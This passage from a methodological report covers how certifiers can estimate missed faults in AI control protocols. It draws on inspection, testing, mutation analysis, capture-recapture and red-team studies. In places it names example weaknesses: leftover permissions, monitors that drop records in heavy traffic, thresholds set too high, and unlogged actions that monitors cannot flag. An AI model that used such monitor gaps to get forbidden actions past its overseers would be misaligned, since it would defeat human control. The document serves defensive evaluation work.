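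If we assume that finding one fault in Program 2 makes a person no more or less likely to find another, the chance that none of the eight faults survives is the product of their individual chances of being found. That chance is about 0.3 percent after one check, 5.6 percent after two checks, and 20 percent after one check and one test.

Replacing the second check with a test modestly reduces the average number of faults left, from about 2.0 of the eight to about 1.4, but it makes a clean program three and a half times as likely. The second effect is larger because a single remaining fault keeps a program from being clean. After two checks, fault 2 survives 66 percent of the time and fault 8 survives 60 percent of the time, so the program is rarely clean even when the checkers have found everything else. After a check and a test, no fault survives more than 30 percent of the time.

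The same calculation for Program 1 gives 0.5 percent, 7.5 percent and 15 percent. Changing the method there doubles the chance of a clean program, even though the covariance was slightly positive.

The independence assumption is certainly wrong to some degree, because some checkers are better than others, and one who finds a fault is more likely to find the next. This should make a fault-free program more likely than calculated under all three plans, but I don't know how much it would change the ratios between them. Even the best plan leaves at least one fault in the program most of the time, so a certifier who needs every fault gone would be wrong to rely on one review and one test of this quality.

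### Programs with other kinds of fault

The railway figures apply to sixteen faults, and a new program will have different ones. Littlewood and colleagues suggest sorting faults into types and applying the miss rates for each type to the new program. In the railway programs, four faults involved the labels that specify which way trains may move over a section of track. Checkers missed these 70 percent of the time and testers 29 percent. For the other twelve faults, checkers missed 33 percent and testers 55 percent.

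A certifier who can guess the mix of fault types in a new program can predict how well each plan would do. For a program with equal numbers of the two types, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that one check and one test would leave 19.4 percent of the faults, while two tests would leave 19.2 percent. Repeating the better method, testing, would therefore leave slightly fewer faults than using both methods, despite a negative covariance.

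That example weakens the case for mixing methods less than it seems to. It uses one rate for each type of fault, which ignores the differences between faults of the same type, and those differences make repeating a method less effective. Littlewood and colleagues note that this shortcut is too optimistic about repeated methods. If faults within each type vary as much as they did in the railway programs, two tests would leave about 23 percent, and the mixed plan would do better. Mathematically, repeating the better method still beats mixing if the other method is poor enough.

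Basili and Selby's experiment gives a less encouraging result. Weighted by fault type as in the previous section, reading missed 51 percent of the faults and functional testing missed 52 percent. If the two methods missed faults independently, using both would miss 26 percent. Multiplying the miss rates separately for each fault type gives 28 percent instead.

So the covariance between types was positive. Computation faults were fairly easy for both groups and data faults were hard for both, which outweighed the control and interface faults, where the groups had opposite strengths. The covariance among faults of the same type may have been negative, but we can't tell from these figures. A certifier clearly can't count on a negative covariance like the one in Program 2.

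In all three cases the combined result was within four points of what independence predicts: 19.9 percent against a predicted 19.4 in Program 1, 17.9 against 21.7 in Program 2, and 28 against 26 here. Without better evidence, it seems reasonable to guess that a different method will find about the same share of the remaining faults as it would find in a system that had not been checked. That guess would be too high for a repeat of the first method.

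### Experiments on repeating an inspection

The model predicts diminishing returns from repetition, and inspection experiments have generally found them. Wagner describes a study by Biffl and colleagues in which a first inspection found 46 percent of the defects and a reinspection found 21 percent. If the 21 percent is a share of all the original defects, the reinspection found 39 percent of those that were left; otherwise, it found 21 percent of them. Either way, it found a smaller share of the defects present than the first inspection did. The inspectors' rate also fell, from 0.82 defects per person-hour to 0.53.

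Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested repeated inspection on a commercial project at Lucent Technologies, a new compiler for telephone switching software. Over 18 months, developers carried out 88 inspections, each covering a unit of about 300 lines. The researchers randomly assigned each unit one or two teams, with one, two or four reviewers per team besides the author. Nobody knew how many defects each unit had, so they compared the number found per thousand lines.

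Teams of two found more than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. A second team helped only when each team had one person. Two teams of two did no better than one team of two or one team of four. Porter and colleagues concluded that a second session may not be worth the extra effort.

This is worse than the model predicts, since a second team should find at least some of the faults that the first one missed. It is also hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which two teams inspected the same unit and found almost entirely different defects. An author who had cancelled the second team's session would therefore have missed nearly everything that team found.

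The two results come from different comparisons. The overlap compares two teams that inspected the same unit, while the finding that a second team made no difference compares units inspected by two teams with units inspected by one. A typical inspection found only three or four defects, and the code varied a great deal, with many more defects found in early units than in later ones. That variation could have hidden a real gain from the second team. Alternatively, teams may have found less when they knew or suspected that another team would inspect the same code.

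Porter and colleagues also tried having the author repair the first team's defects before the second team began. With teams of two, the median time to complete an inspection rose to 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. Only four inspections were run this way before the project dropped it, so the size of the delay is uncertain. A certifier who wants a red team to attack the repaired system should expect some delay.

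All the reviewers at Lucent read in the same unsystematic way, with no checklist and no assigned specialities, so the experiment is not direct evidence about adding a test. Porter and colleagues thought that large improvements would have to come from better ways of detecting defects, not from rearranging the reviewers. In the model's terms, rearranging the teams does not change the difficulty function.

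### Experiments on combining methods

Few experiments have studied inspection and testing together. Laitenberger, Freimut and Schlich (2002), in *The combination of inspection and testing technologies*, found many studies of each method alone but very little published work on combining them. The experiments that exist compare different things, and some can't separate the benefit of a second method from the benefit of a second person.

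*A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (Myers, 1978) compared seven methods of finding errors in a small program, with 59 experienced data processing professionals as subjects. The most effective, in both errors found and cost, used pairs of people who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings.

*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes the main groups in Myers's experiment, which used a program with 63 statements and 15 known faults. Sixteen people tested the program using only its specification, another sixteen tested it with the program text as well, and nine teams of three inspected it. The three groups did not differ significantly in effectiveness, and people found only about a third of the faults on average. Myers assigned people to groups according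 to their experience, so the groups were not random samples.

Individual testers found so few faults that a second person has many left to find. Those who used only the specification found 36 percent on average. By the formula for repeated methods, two of them would together find at most 59 percent, and less if some faults were harder to find than others. The success of the pairs is good evidence for having a second person test independently, but it doesn't show that the second person should use a different method.

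Myers also found that the ability to detect certain types of error varied from method to method. A negative covariance requires such variation, but the calculation from Basili and Selby's data shows that variation alone is not sufficient. Methods can differ on some types of fault and still share most of their difficulties.

Roper and colleagues came closer to answering the certifier's question. The three techniques in their experiment performed about equally well alone but were consistently much more effective in combination. This supports combining methods, but a combination also involves more work than a single method. Measuring how much of the gain came from using different methods would require comparing a reader and a tester with two readers and with two testers, as the railway figures allow.

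Laitenberger's 1998 experiment is the closest to a certifier's decision because it used code inspection first and then structural testing. According to Runeson and colleagues, he concluded that the gains from using both were limited. This is the clearest experimental result against the hopeful case in the model.

One explanation may be that structural testers work from the same program text the inspectors have just read, so nothing prompts either group to look for what the text leaves out. The railway testers worked from what the program was supposed to do, which gave them a different starting point from the checkers. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in their programs and faults.

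Another possibility is that the added method was too weak. Wagner lists a comparison in which individual inspectors found 52 percent of the defects on average, while teams doing structural testing found 17 percent. Even if the testing found none of the same faults as the inspection, it could add at most 17 points. A second inspection could add up to 25 points if the faults were all about equally hard to find. A certifier choosing between a red team and a second review therefore needs an estimate of how good the red team is and a reason to think it will look in different places.

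## How can anyone tell how many faults were missed?

Fagan's method for estimating the errors left after an inspection requires knowing what share of errors inspections find. Nobody has that figure for control protocols, so a certifier has to estimate it from the exercise. She can plant faults and see what share people find, compare the lists of faults found by people who worked independently, or use mutation analysis, which plants many faults by rule.

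### Planting known faults

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an engineer plants 20 faults in a copy of a system without telling the testers where they are. The testers find 12 of them, along with 9 real faults that nobody knew about. They have found 60 percent of the planted faults. If real faults are equally easy to find, the 9 are about 60 percent of the real ones, so the system had about 15 and 6 remain. In general,

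estimated real faults = real faults found × (faults planted ÷ planted faults found).

Chance alone makes this estimate rough. Testers who find anywhere from 36 to 81 percent of such faults in the long run could plausibly find 12 out of 20. Those rates imply between 11 and 25 real faults, so between 2 and 16 remain. If the engineer had planted 100 faults and the testers had found 60, the range would shrink to between 4 and 9, but adding 100 faults to a small system would make it a different system from the one being assessed.

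The estimate also fails if the planted faults are easier or harder to find than the real ones. If the testers in the example find real faults only half as often as planted ones, the system had 30 real faults and 21 remain.

Even experienced engineers struggle to plant faults that are as hard to detect as real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied eight C programs. One was Space, a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults found during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller and contained faults planted by ten people, who tried to make them as realistic as possible. On average, 14 percent of the available test cases exposed a given real fault in Space, but only 3.5 percent exposed a given planted fault in the other programs. One reason is that the people who prepared the seven programs had discarded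 every fault that 350 or more test cases detected, about 38 percent of the original set. A certifier who scored testers on faults like these would underestimate the testers and overestimate how many real faults remained.

Gopinath, Görz and Groce (2022) point out in *Mutation Analysis* that people who plant faults also have preconceptions about which faults are likely and where. Reusing recorded faults from earlier systems avoids this guesswork but introduces a different bias. Those faults were recorded because some method found them, so scoring with them favours methods that find the kinds of faults people already know how to find.

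### Comparing independent lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and it works for reviewers too. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 faults, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If she found half of all the faults, her 20 imply a total of 40. Together the two have found 32, so 8 remain. In general,

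estimated total = (faults on the first list × faults on the second list) ÷ faults on both.

The method needs no planted faults, but it assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as a fault the first one found. The previous section gave reasons to doubt this. Suppose a design has 50 faults like the alarm fault, which a reviewer finds with probability 0.8, and 50 like the permission fault, which a reviewer finds with probability 0.2. On average, two reviewers would each find 50 faults, with 34 on both lists, so together they would find 66. The formula would estimate a total of about 74, which implies that they missed about 8 faults, when the actual number is 34.

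If the second person is a tester with the opposite strengths, the formula overestimates the total instead. The two lists then share only 16 faults, and the formula gives a total of 156. Together the two people have found 84, so 72 faults seem to remain when only 16 do.

Both errors appear in the railway signalling experiment. Program 2 had eight planted faults, but applying the formula to the average results gives 6.7 for two checkers and 9.2 for a checker and a tester. So if a red team's list has little in common with the reviewers' list, the certifier can't tell from the lists whether many faults are left or the two groups just looked in different places.

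Researchers have used capture-recapture on software inspections since 1992. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the first decade in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations recommended a version called Mh-JK, which allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Its estimate depends on the faults that only one reviewer found, since these suggest that others were missed. In its simplest form, with two reviewers, it adds half the number of such faults to the total found. In the example with 100 faults, 32 appear on only one reviewer's list, so the estimate is 66 + 16 = 82, which is better than 74 but still too low. Petersson and colleagues also noted that there was too little experience with the method in practice.

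No version can count faults that none of the reviewers could have found, such as a leftover permission that appears in no document.

### Mutation analysis, step by step

In mutation analysis, a program inserts the faults. It makes many copies of the system under test, called mutants, each with one small change. The rules for making these changes are called mutation operators. Common ones replace a constant, swap one arithmetic or comparison sign for another, change the condition on a branch, or delete a statement.

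Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and a program holds any action that scores 80 or more. The testers have written two tests, which check that the program holds an action with a score of 100 and lets through an action with a score of 20. The table shows five mutants of this program.

| Change to the program | Effect | Result of the two tests |
|---|---|---|
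| "80 or more" becomes "more than 80" | An action scoring 80 goes through | Survives |
| 80 becomes 81 | An action scoring 80 goes through | Survives |
| 80 becomes 79 | None, because no action scores 79 | Survives |
| The condition is reversed | Suspicious actions go through and harmless ones don't | Killed |
| The instruction to hold the action disappears | Every action goes through | Killed |

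A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. A mutant that passes every test survives, and most survivors indicate a missing test. Here, a third test with a score of exactly 80 would kill the first two mutants. Those two behave identically, so counting both of them counts the same gap in the testing twice.

No test can kill the third mutant, because it behaves exactly like the original. It is an equivalent mutant, and testers should leave it out of the count. The mutation score is then

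mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The two tests score 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, and adding the third test would raise the score to 100 percent. If tests of this quality also caught 50 percent of real faults, testers who had found 6 real faults with them would have missed about 6 more.

No program can identify all equivalent mutants, so people have to examine the rest by hand. Earlier studies cited in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) put them at 10 to 23 percent of all mutants. Andrews and colleagues treated every mutant that survived all the available tests as equivalent, which makes scores too high if some of those mutants were real faults that the tests missed.

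Other counting rules can matter even more. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), counting mutants in code that the tests never ran lowers the tests' mutation score from 41 percent to 26 percent. A certifier given a high mutation score should ask which mutants it excludes.

### The assumptions behind mutation analysis

Mutants contain tiny faults, and real faults can be much larger, but two assumptions justify using mutants to learn about real faults. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write correct or nearly correct code, so real faults are usually small departures from a correct program. The coupling effect is that tests good enough to catch small faults will also catch most of the larger faults that combine them. For example, tests that catch a wrong threshold and a missing hold instruction separately will probably also catch a program with both.

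The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, describe two early single-project studies, which classed about 20 percent and about 85 percent of faults as simple. A later survey of more than 4,000 open-source projects found that most real faults differed from the corrected code by much more than a typical mutation. Stein and colleagues think the survey set too strict a standard, because a competent programmer can make a mistake that takes several small changes to repair. They also point out that around 40 percent of entries labelled as bugs in project records are requests for improvements or other changes.

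In their own experiment, they took 397 real faults from five Java projects and tried to recreate each one by applying mutations, one after another, to the repaired code. They concluded that programmers seem to write nearly correct code, but that the usual mutation operators can't reliably reproduce programmers' faults, mainly because the operators don't add new method calls or blocks of code.

The coupling effect matters more to a certifier, because mutants don't need to look like real faults if the tests that catch the mutants also catch the faults.

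### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

To compare mutants with real faults, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases for each of their programs. In the program Space, the sets detected an average of 75 percent of the mutants and 77 percent of the real faults. In the seven programs with hand-planted faults, the detection rate averaged 22 percentage points lower for the planted faults than for the mutants. The researchers concluded that mutants were a good stand-in for real faults and that hand-planted faults were too hard to detect.

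But only one of the programs, Space, had real faults, and a match between averages doesn't mean that a test set's score predicts how many real faults it will find. The test sets for Space killed between 65 and 82 percent of the mutants but detected between 53 and 97 percent of the real faults. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the share of mutants killed and the share of real faults detected.

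Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used far more faults, 357 from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants stand in for that fault, that test should also kill some mutants that the others missed. This happened for 73 percent of the faults.

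Part of that success arises because a new test often runs code that no earlier test had run, and it kills mutants there whether or not they are related to the fault. When the new test ran no new code, it killed extra mutants in 59 percent of cases, and only two on average.

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 sets of tests automatically. Sets that detected a real fault tended to have higher mutation scores than sets that missed it, even when the comparison was limited to code that both sets had run. In four of the five programs, the mutation score predicted detection better than the share of statements executed did.

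Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) did a similar analysis at Google in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, using 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. They checked whether any mutant in the faulty code survived the tests of the time but was killed by the tests developers added with the fix. A developer who had seen such a mutant might have written the missing test and caught the bug. Such mutants existed for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70 percent. The researchers had to leave out 222 bugs in code that too many other programs depended on, so the figure may not hold for the most widely shared parts of a system.

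The agreement between 73 and 70 percent is reassuring, since the companies, programs and programming languages were mostly different. But both figures give the share of faults that have at least one matching mutant, and most mutants don't match any fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults and found that fewer than 10 percent of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants*, used a stricter standard and found that only 2 percent of the mutants that tests could kill would lead a tester to a real fault.

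A score can therefore rise a lot because the tests kill mutants unrelated to the real faults. Titcheu Chekam and colleagues also report that detection of real faults improves markedly only once the score is high. A rise from 40 to 60 percent may reflect little improvement in finding real faults, and a score of 60 percent does not mean that the tests found 60 percent of them.

Researchers also disagree about whether the score adds anything to a simple count of the tests. Larger sets of tests kill more mutants and find more faults, so the two would rise together even if they had no other connection. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) studied a large collection of real faults and found only weak correlations between score and detection after controlling for the number of tests, as *Oracles That Cannot Fail* recounts. That is a serious objection to the 2014 results, which controlled for the code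 that the tests ran but not for the number of tests. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* that the number of tests is not a confounding variable, so the earlier findings don't really contradict each other.

The dispute matters less to a certifier than to a researcher. A certifier can judge whether a finished exercise was thorough without separating the red team's skill from its effort. She does need to separate them when choosing between two red teams, and she should then give both the same amount of time.

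### Faults written by language models

All these comparisons used mutants made by fixed rules, but researchers now also use language models to write them. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, notes that rule-based tools produce many trivial, redundant or equivalent mutants, and that language models produce more realistic faults. Most such methods give the model only the program, with no information about what the existing tests cover. Kiele's method also gives it the tests, so that it can target what they don't cover, and then uses a larger set of tests to check whether the surviving mutants are genuine bugs. Other researchers have tried using language models for the tedious job of recognising equivalent mutants, as in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026).

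Language models could write plausible flaws into the English parts of a control protocol, such as a page about who responds to an alarm. A fixed rule can change a sign in a program but can't do this, which is a limit that matters a lot for control protocols.

More realistic faults are not necessarily more representative, though. A mutant aimed at gaps in the tests is harder to kill than a typical fault, as were the faults that people planted in the seven small C programs. Such mutants are useful for improving the tests, but they would make the estimate of remaining faults too high. If the same model plants the faults and then reviews the system, its score may be too high, because it may be unusually good at spotting the kinds of mistake it tends to invent. The 70 and 73 percent figures don't apply to these mutants, so estimating remaining faults with them would require a new comparison with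 real faults.

### How well people judge their own thoroughness

Asking the testers how much they missed would take much less work than any of this. However, the professionals in Basili and Selby's study overestimated how much they had found, and later experiments give little reason to trust such judgements more.

Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020), in *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, had students apply two testing techniques and one reading technique, then asked them which had found the most defects. The students often chose wrongly. None of the three techniques was significantly more popular among the 23 students in the first experiment, so a shared preference doesn't explain the errors. Similar results don't explain them either, because the techniques' actual results differed enough for the students to tell them apart. In a repeat with 37 students, judgements were more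 accurate for reading than for testing, which fits the earlier finding that readers were the best judges of their own results.

Vegas and colleagues suggest that the students were judging how well they had applied each technique. A red team could easily make the same mistake. A team that carried out its whole plan of attack smoothly will feel that it was thorough, but that feeling is no evidence about attacks the plan left out.

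Testers may also overlook failures their tests have already caused. *Efectividad de técnicas de prueba de software aplicadas por sujetos novicios* (2015) describes an experiment with first-year students whose functional tests revealed 21 percent of the defects and whose structural tests revealed 16 percent. The students noticed only 4.2 and 4.5 percent. This is an extreme case, since more advanced students in earlier experiments had observed over half the defects. But a tester who overlooks a failure cannot include it in an estimate of what she missed.

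### Scoring a red team and a review

A better approach is to use positive controls, which are systems known to contain a fault, to measure how often each method finds that fault. For the red team, the certifier can have somebody plant weaknesses in a copy of the protocol, such as a leftover permission, a monitor that drops records in heavy traffic or a threshold set slightly too high. For the reviewers, she can have somebody plant flaws in a copy of the safety argument by deleting a necessary condition, changing "all" to "most" or citing a test of an older version. These edits are roughly equivalent to mutation operators. Neither group should know what the flaws are or how many there are.

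Görz and colleagues scored automated attackers this way on a much larger scale. They tested four fuzzers on seven programs with 141,278 mutations in total. Security testers use fuzzers to find vulnerabilities by feeding a system many unusual inputs to make it fail. The best fuzzer ran the changed code for 30.9 percent of the mutations and detected 28.3 percent of those, or about 9 percent of all the mutations.

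The fuzzer needed better inputs because it never reached most of the mutations. It also needed a better way to detect faults, because it missed most of the mutations it did reach. It could recognise only obvious failures such as a crash, and many mutants misbehaved without crashing. Adding a tool that detects certain memory errors raised the detection rate for reached mutations to 34.2 percent. A certifier should likewise record whether the red team reached the part of the system with the planted weakness, whether its attack worked, and whether anyone noticed that it had worked.

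Many mutants are harmless or extremely hard to trigger, so the low score doesn't mean that fuzzers find only 9 percent of real vulnerabilities. Görz and colleagues recommend using the score to compare fuzzers and measure progress.

A human red team can't attack 141,278 mutants, so the certifier has to work with a few dozen planted weaknesses at most. Even if a team finds 10 out of 10, its true rate of finding such weaknesses could plausibly be as low as 74 percent. With 30 out of 30, the lower limit rises to about 90 percent.

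A red team with a goal may also stop as soon as it succeeds. If a copy contains five weaknesses and the team uses the easiest one to get a forbidden action past the monitors, the certifier may learn nothing about the other four. Mutation analysis normally avoids this by putting one change in each copy. To save time, Görz and colleagues combined changes that were unlikely to affect each other, and a certifier could do the same if she tells the team to keep going after its first success. She should also include some copies with nothing planted, to see how often the team reports a weakness that isn't there.

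Planted faults can also measure the red team's added yield directly. Suppose somebody plants 30 faults in a protocol and updates the documents wherever a real fault of that kind would show up in them. The reviewers find 15, and the red team finds 12, including 5 that the reviewers missed. The added yield is 5 out of 30, or 17 percent, with a plausible range of about 6 to 35 percent. This calculation doesn't assume that the reviewers and the red team find faults independently, because the certifier knows which planted faults each group missed.

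The result depends on the mix of faults. If 20 of the 30 were leftover permissions that appear in no document, the reviewers could find at most 10 and the red team would look very valuable. If all 30 were gaps in the written rules, the reviewers would have the advantage. The certifier should therefore choose the mix before she sees any results and report the added yield separately for each kind of fault.

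### Faults unlike any that were planted

A score on planted faults can't show how well a team would find kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant. Studies of mutation analysis give some idea of how common such faults are in ordinary software. Just and colleagues examined the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant. Stronger or additional operators could have dealt with 32 of them. They could see no operator that would help with the other 63, which were about 17 percent of all the faults in the study. In most of the 63, the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm, and the repair was to change or rewrite it.

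Petrović and colleagues randomly sampled 50 of their 459 uncoupled bugs and found no obvious mutation operator for 23 of them, which suggests an estimated 14 percent of all the bugs had none. The 23 included subtle configuration changes and mistakes in higher-level specifications or protocols. They concluded that mutation analysis helps check whether a program carries out an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm.

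Those gaps are a problem for a certifier, because the unstaffed alarm and the leftover permission are faults of just these kinds. She can now plant both by hand, but not a similar fault that nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose 17 percent of a protocol's faults are unlike any that were planted, and a red team finds 90 percent of the faults that resemble planted ones. It then finds 75 percent of all faults if it misses every unfamiliar one, and 92 percent if it catches them all. The 17 percent figure comes from well-tested Java programs, and the share could be much larger in a new kind of system whose builders have seen few failures.

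Practice can raise a red team's score on planted weaknesses without making the team better at finding unfamiliar ones. At Google, the more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the fewer new mutants survived there, which is good for the software. A red team that meets the same kinds of planted weakness every year will also get better at finding them. Changing the kinds of weakness between exercises, and having outsiders choose them, would reduce this effect. A low score is easier to interpret, because a team that misses half of the weaknesses its own colleagues could think of is unlikely to do better on those that nobody has thought of.

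## What changes when an attacker is looking for the faults?

Ordinary users run into faults in proportion to how often normal use triggers them. An attacker searches for one exploitable fault and can then use it as often as he likes. This changes which faults are worth finding, so it can also change which method is worth using.

### Accidents and attacks

Suppose an attacker searches the earlier program, which has one common fault and twenty rare ones. The attacker needs only one fault and has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, however rarely ordinary use triggers it.

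| Faults repaired | Failures per million ordinary requests | Chance that the attacker finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,020 | 89% |
| The common one | 20 | 88% |
| The twenty rare ones | 1,000 | 10% |

Repairing the common fault prevents 98 percent of the accidental failures but hardly affects the attacker. Repairing the twenty rare faults stops the attacker most of the time, although it does almost nothing for ordinary users. The tester with a checklist of odd cases barely improved reliability but would be the better one to hire against an attacker.

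Real attackers find some faults more easily than others. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a control protocol has two faults. An attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding the first, a leftover permission, and a 20 percent chance of finding the second, a monitor that drops records in heavy traffic. If nobody repairs either fault, the attacker has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one.

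A red team and a design review might each find half of these faults on average. The red team works the way attackers do, so it finds the permission with probability 0.8 and the monitor fault with probability 0.2. For the design review, these probabilities are reversed. After developers fix what the red team found, an attacker has a 29 percent chance of finding a remaining fault. After they fix what the review found instead, the chance is 65 percent, because the review usually misses the permission.

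This is a good reason to prefer a red team to an equally effective review, but only if the red team resembles the attackers. If the attacker has a copy of the design and works mainly by reading it, the review could be more useful. A red team with two weeks may also miss faults that an attacker with a year would find.

### One reader and one scanner

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit to do harm. Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, looked for vulnerabilities in nine versions of the same small website, each written in 30 hours by a different professional team for a programming contest. The site let people register, take a personality test and contact each other, and the versions ranged from about 1,100 to 3,700 lines of code.

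Finifter, who had done security reviews before, read all nine in random order. He confirmed each vulnerability he suspected by building a working exploit, so his review involved running some code as well as reading it. The researchers also used a scanner, a program that sends attack inputs to a running website without seeing its code, and checked its findings by hand.

| | Found only by the reader | Found only by the scanner | Found by both | Total |
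|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Perl version | 12 | 3 | 18 | 33 |
| The other eight versions | 40 | 17 | 1 | 58 |
| All nine | 52 | 20 | 19 | 91 |

The reader found 71 vulnerabilities and the scanner 39. The scanner's added yield was 20 of the 91 known vulnerabilities, or 22 percent.

Almost all of the overlap came from the Perl version, which had no protection against cross-site scripting, an attack in which text the attacker enters on a website runs as a program in another user's browser. On the other eight websites, the two methods had only one of 58 vulnerabilities in common. The capture-recapture formula gives wrong totals when two methods look for different things. It estimates 146 vulnerabilities for all nine websites but an impossible 738 for the eight without the Perl version.

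The reviews took 26 hours in total, or about 22 minutes for each vulnerability found. Finifter and Wagner give no comparable time for the scanner but say it costs little compared with a review. They recommend that anyone who can afford a review add a scan.

They also examined the 20 vulnerabilities that the reader missed. For eight of them, he had found a similar one elsewhere in the same version, so he knew what to look for but overlooked it. Another eight were in the frameworks, the ready-made code the teams had built on, which he had not read. He may have lacked the knowledge to find the other four. A second careful reader might have caught the first eight, but could have caught the eight in the frameworks only if the review had covered that code. A control protocol also relies on software that its designers did not write, and running the whole system tests that software too.

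The 22 percent is weak evidence about what human attackers would add, because the study had only one reader and a scanner is a poor substitute for a skilled red team.

### Four methods on medical records systems

Two further studies included human attackers. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) examined three medical records systems of about 280,000 to 490,000 lines of code. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a system of nearly four million lines that clinics and hospitals in many countries use.

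Both studies compared two ways for people to attack a running system and two kinds of automated tool. In scripted penetration testing, the tester writes test cases from a list of security requirements and then runs them. In exploratory penetration testing, the tester makes up attacks as he learns about the system. Scanners attack the running system automatically, while static analysis tools search the program text for suspicious patterns. The static tools are the only stand-in for code reading in these comparisons, because nobody read all the code by hand. Elder and colleagues considered that infeasible for a system as large as OpenMRS.

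A team of five researchers and 63 students from a graduate security course did the work on OpenMRS. The students had a median of one year of industry experience, and most had worked little on security. The researchers checked all the reports, merged those that described the same vulnerability, and sorted the results by severity. The times in the table come from the students' coursework.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other method | Minutes per vulnerability |
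|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 51 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 27 |
| Scripted testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 87 |
| Scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 109 |
| All methods | 1,033 | 329 | | |

The static tools and the three methods that ran the system found only one vulnerability in common. The tools found 823 vulnerabilities, and running the system added another 210, or 20 percent of the total. Among the more severe vulnerabilities, running the system added 187 of 329, or 57 percent.

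The 57 percent is probably too high, because the severity ratings favoured the testers. Exploratory testers found 100 cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, which the researchers kept in the severe group because students had found them so quickly. That is reasonable, since attackers could presumably find them quickly too, but it means that vulnerabilities were rated as more severe partly because they were easy to find by testing. If all 100 had gone into the less severe group, running the system would have added 38 percent of the severe vulnerabilities.

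How quickly each method finds vulnerabilities depends heavily on who uses it. Exploratory testing was the fastest method for the students, but the researchers estimated their own rate with the static tools at 18 to 32 vulnerabilities per hour, compared with the students' 1.17. Only about one in six of the vulnerabilities found with the static tools was severe, so the researchers found roughly three to six severe ones per hour. Exploratory testers would find about two. On these numbers, a certifier should run the static tools first, although their speed doesn't show how many vulnerabilities they miss.

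The students' exploratory testing also shows how returns fall when many people do the same thing. Sixty-two students spent three hours each and reported 484 vulnerabilities. After the researchers removed duplicates and reports they could not confirm, 185 remained, or about one per hour of testing, whereas the average team on its own had reported 2.2 per hour.

### Why the two studies disagree about exploratory testing

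Exploratory testing did much worse in the earlier study. According to Elder and colleagues, six people spent a combined 30 hours on one system and found eight vulnerabilities. One person spent 14 hours on another system and found one, and one person spent 15 hours on a system called Tolven and found none. A scanner found 22 vulnerabilities in Tolven, so the failure to find any in 15 hours was not evidence that the system was secure.

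Scripted testing was much more consistent, finding between 0.55 and 0.94 vulnerabilities per hour on the three earlier systems and 0.69 on OpenMRS. A script probably makes the results depend less on the tester's own ideas, whereas an exploratory tester who gets stuck has no script to follow. A red team working without a script is more like the exploratory testers. It may find more than any other method or nothing at all, so planning around an average is risky.

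Part of the difference between the studies comes from how they counted vulnerabilities. In the earlier study, the scanner seemed to find 710 in one system, or 71 per hour. Elder and colleagues suspect that these were alerts rather than distinct vulnerabilities. On OpenMRS, the scanners produced about 34 correct alerts for every distinct vulnerability, because many attack inputs exposed the same flaw. If the ratio was similar in the earlier study, its scanner found about two vulnerabilities per hour. A red team paid for each successful attack may likewise submit many versions of the same one.

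The results also depended on what testers were looking for. In the earlier study, Austin and colleagues aimed 58 of their 137 scripted tests at logging and auditing, while Elder and colleagues later aimed only 5 of 131 there. The earlier tests were more effective at finding logging failures. On OpenMRS, manual testers found 12 such failures, and static and dynamic tools found none. These failures are especially relevant to control protocols because a monitor can't flag an action that was never logged.

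### How much reviewers differ

The reviewer of the nine websites might have been unusually good or bad, so it matters how much reviewers differ. Finifter's dissertation, *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small content management system with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven, most did poorly, and the best did far better than the worst.

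Neither experience nor education predicted which reviewers would do well. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the variation may come from how willing reviewers were to report something they were unsure about rather than how much they understood. A certifier who chose the reviewer with the fewest false reports might get the one who missed the most real vulnerabilities.

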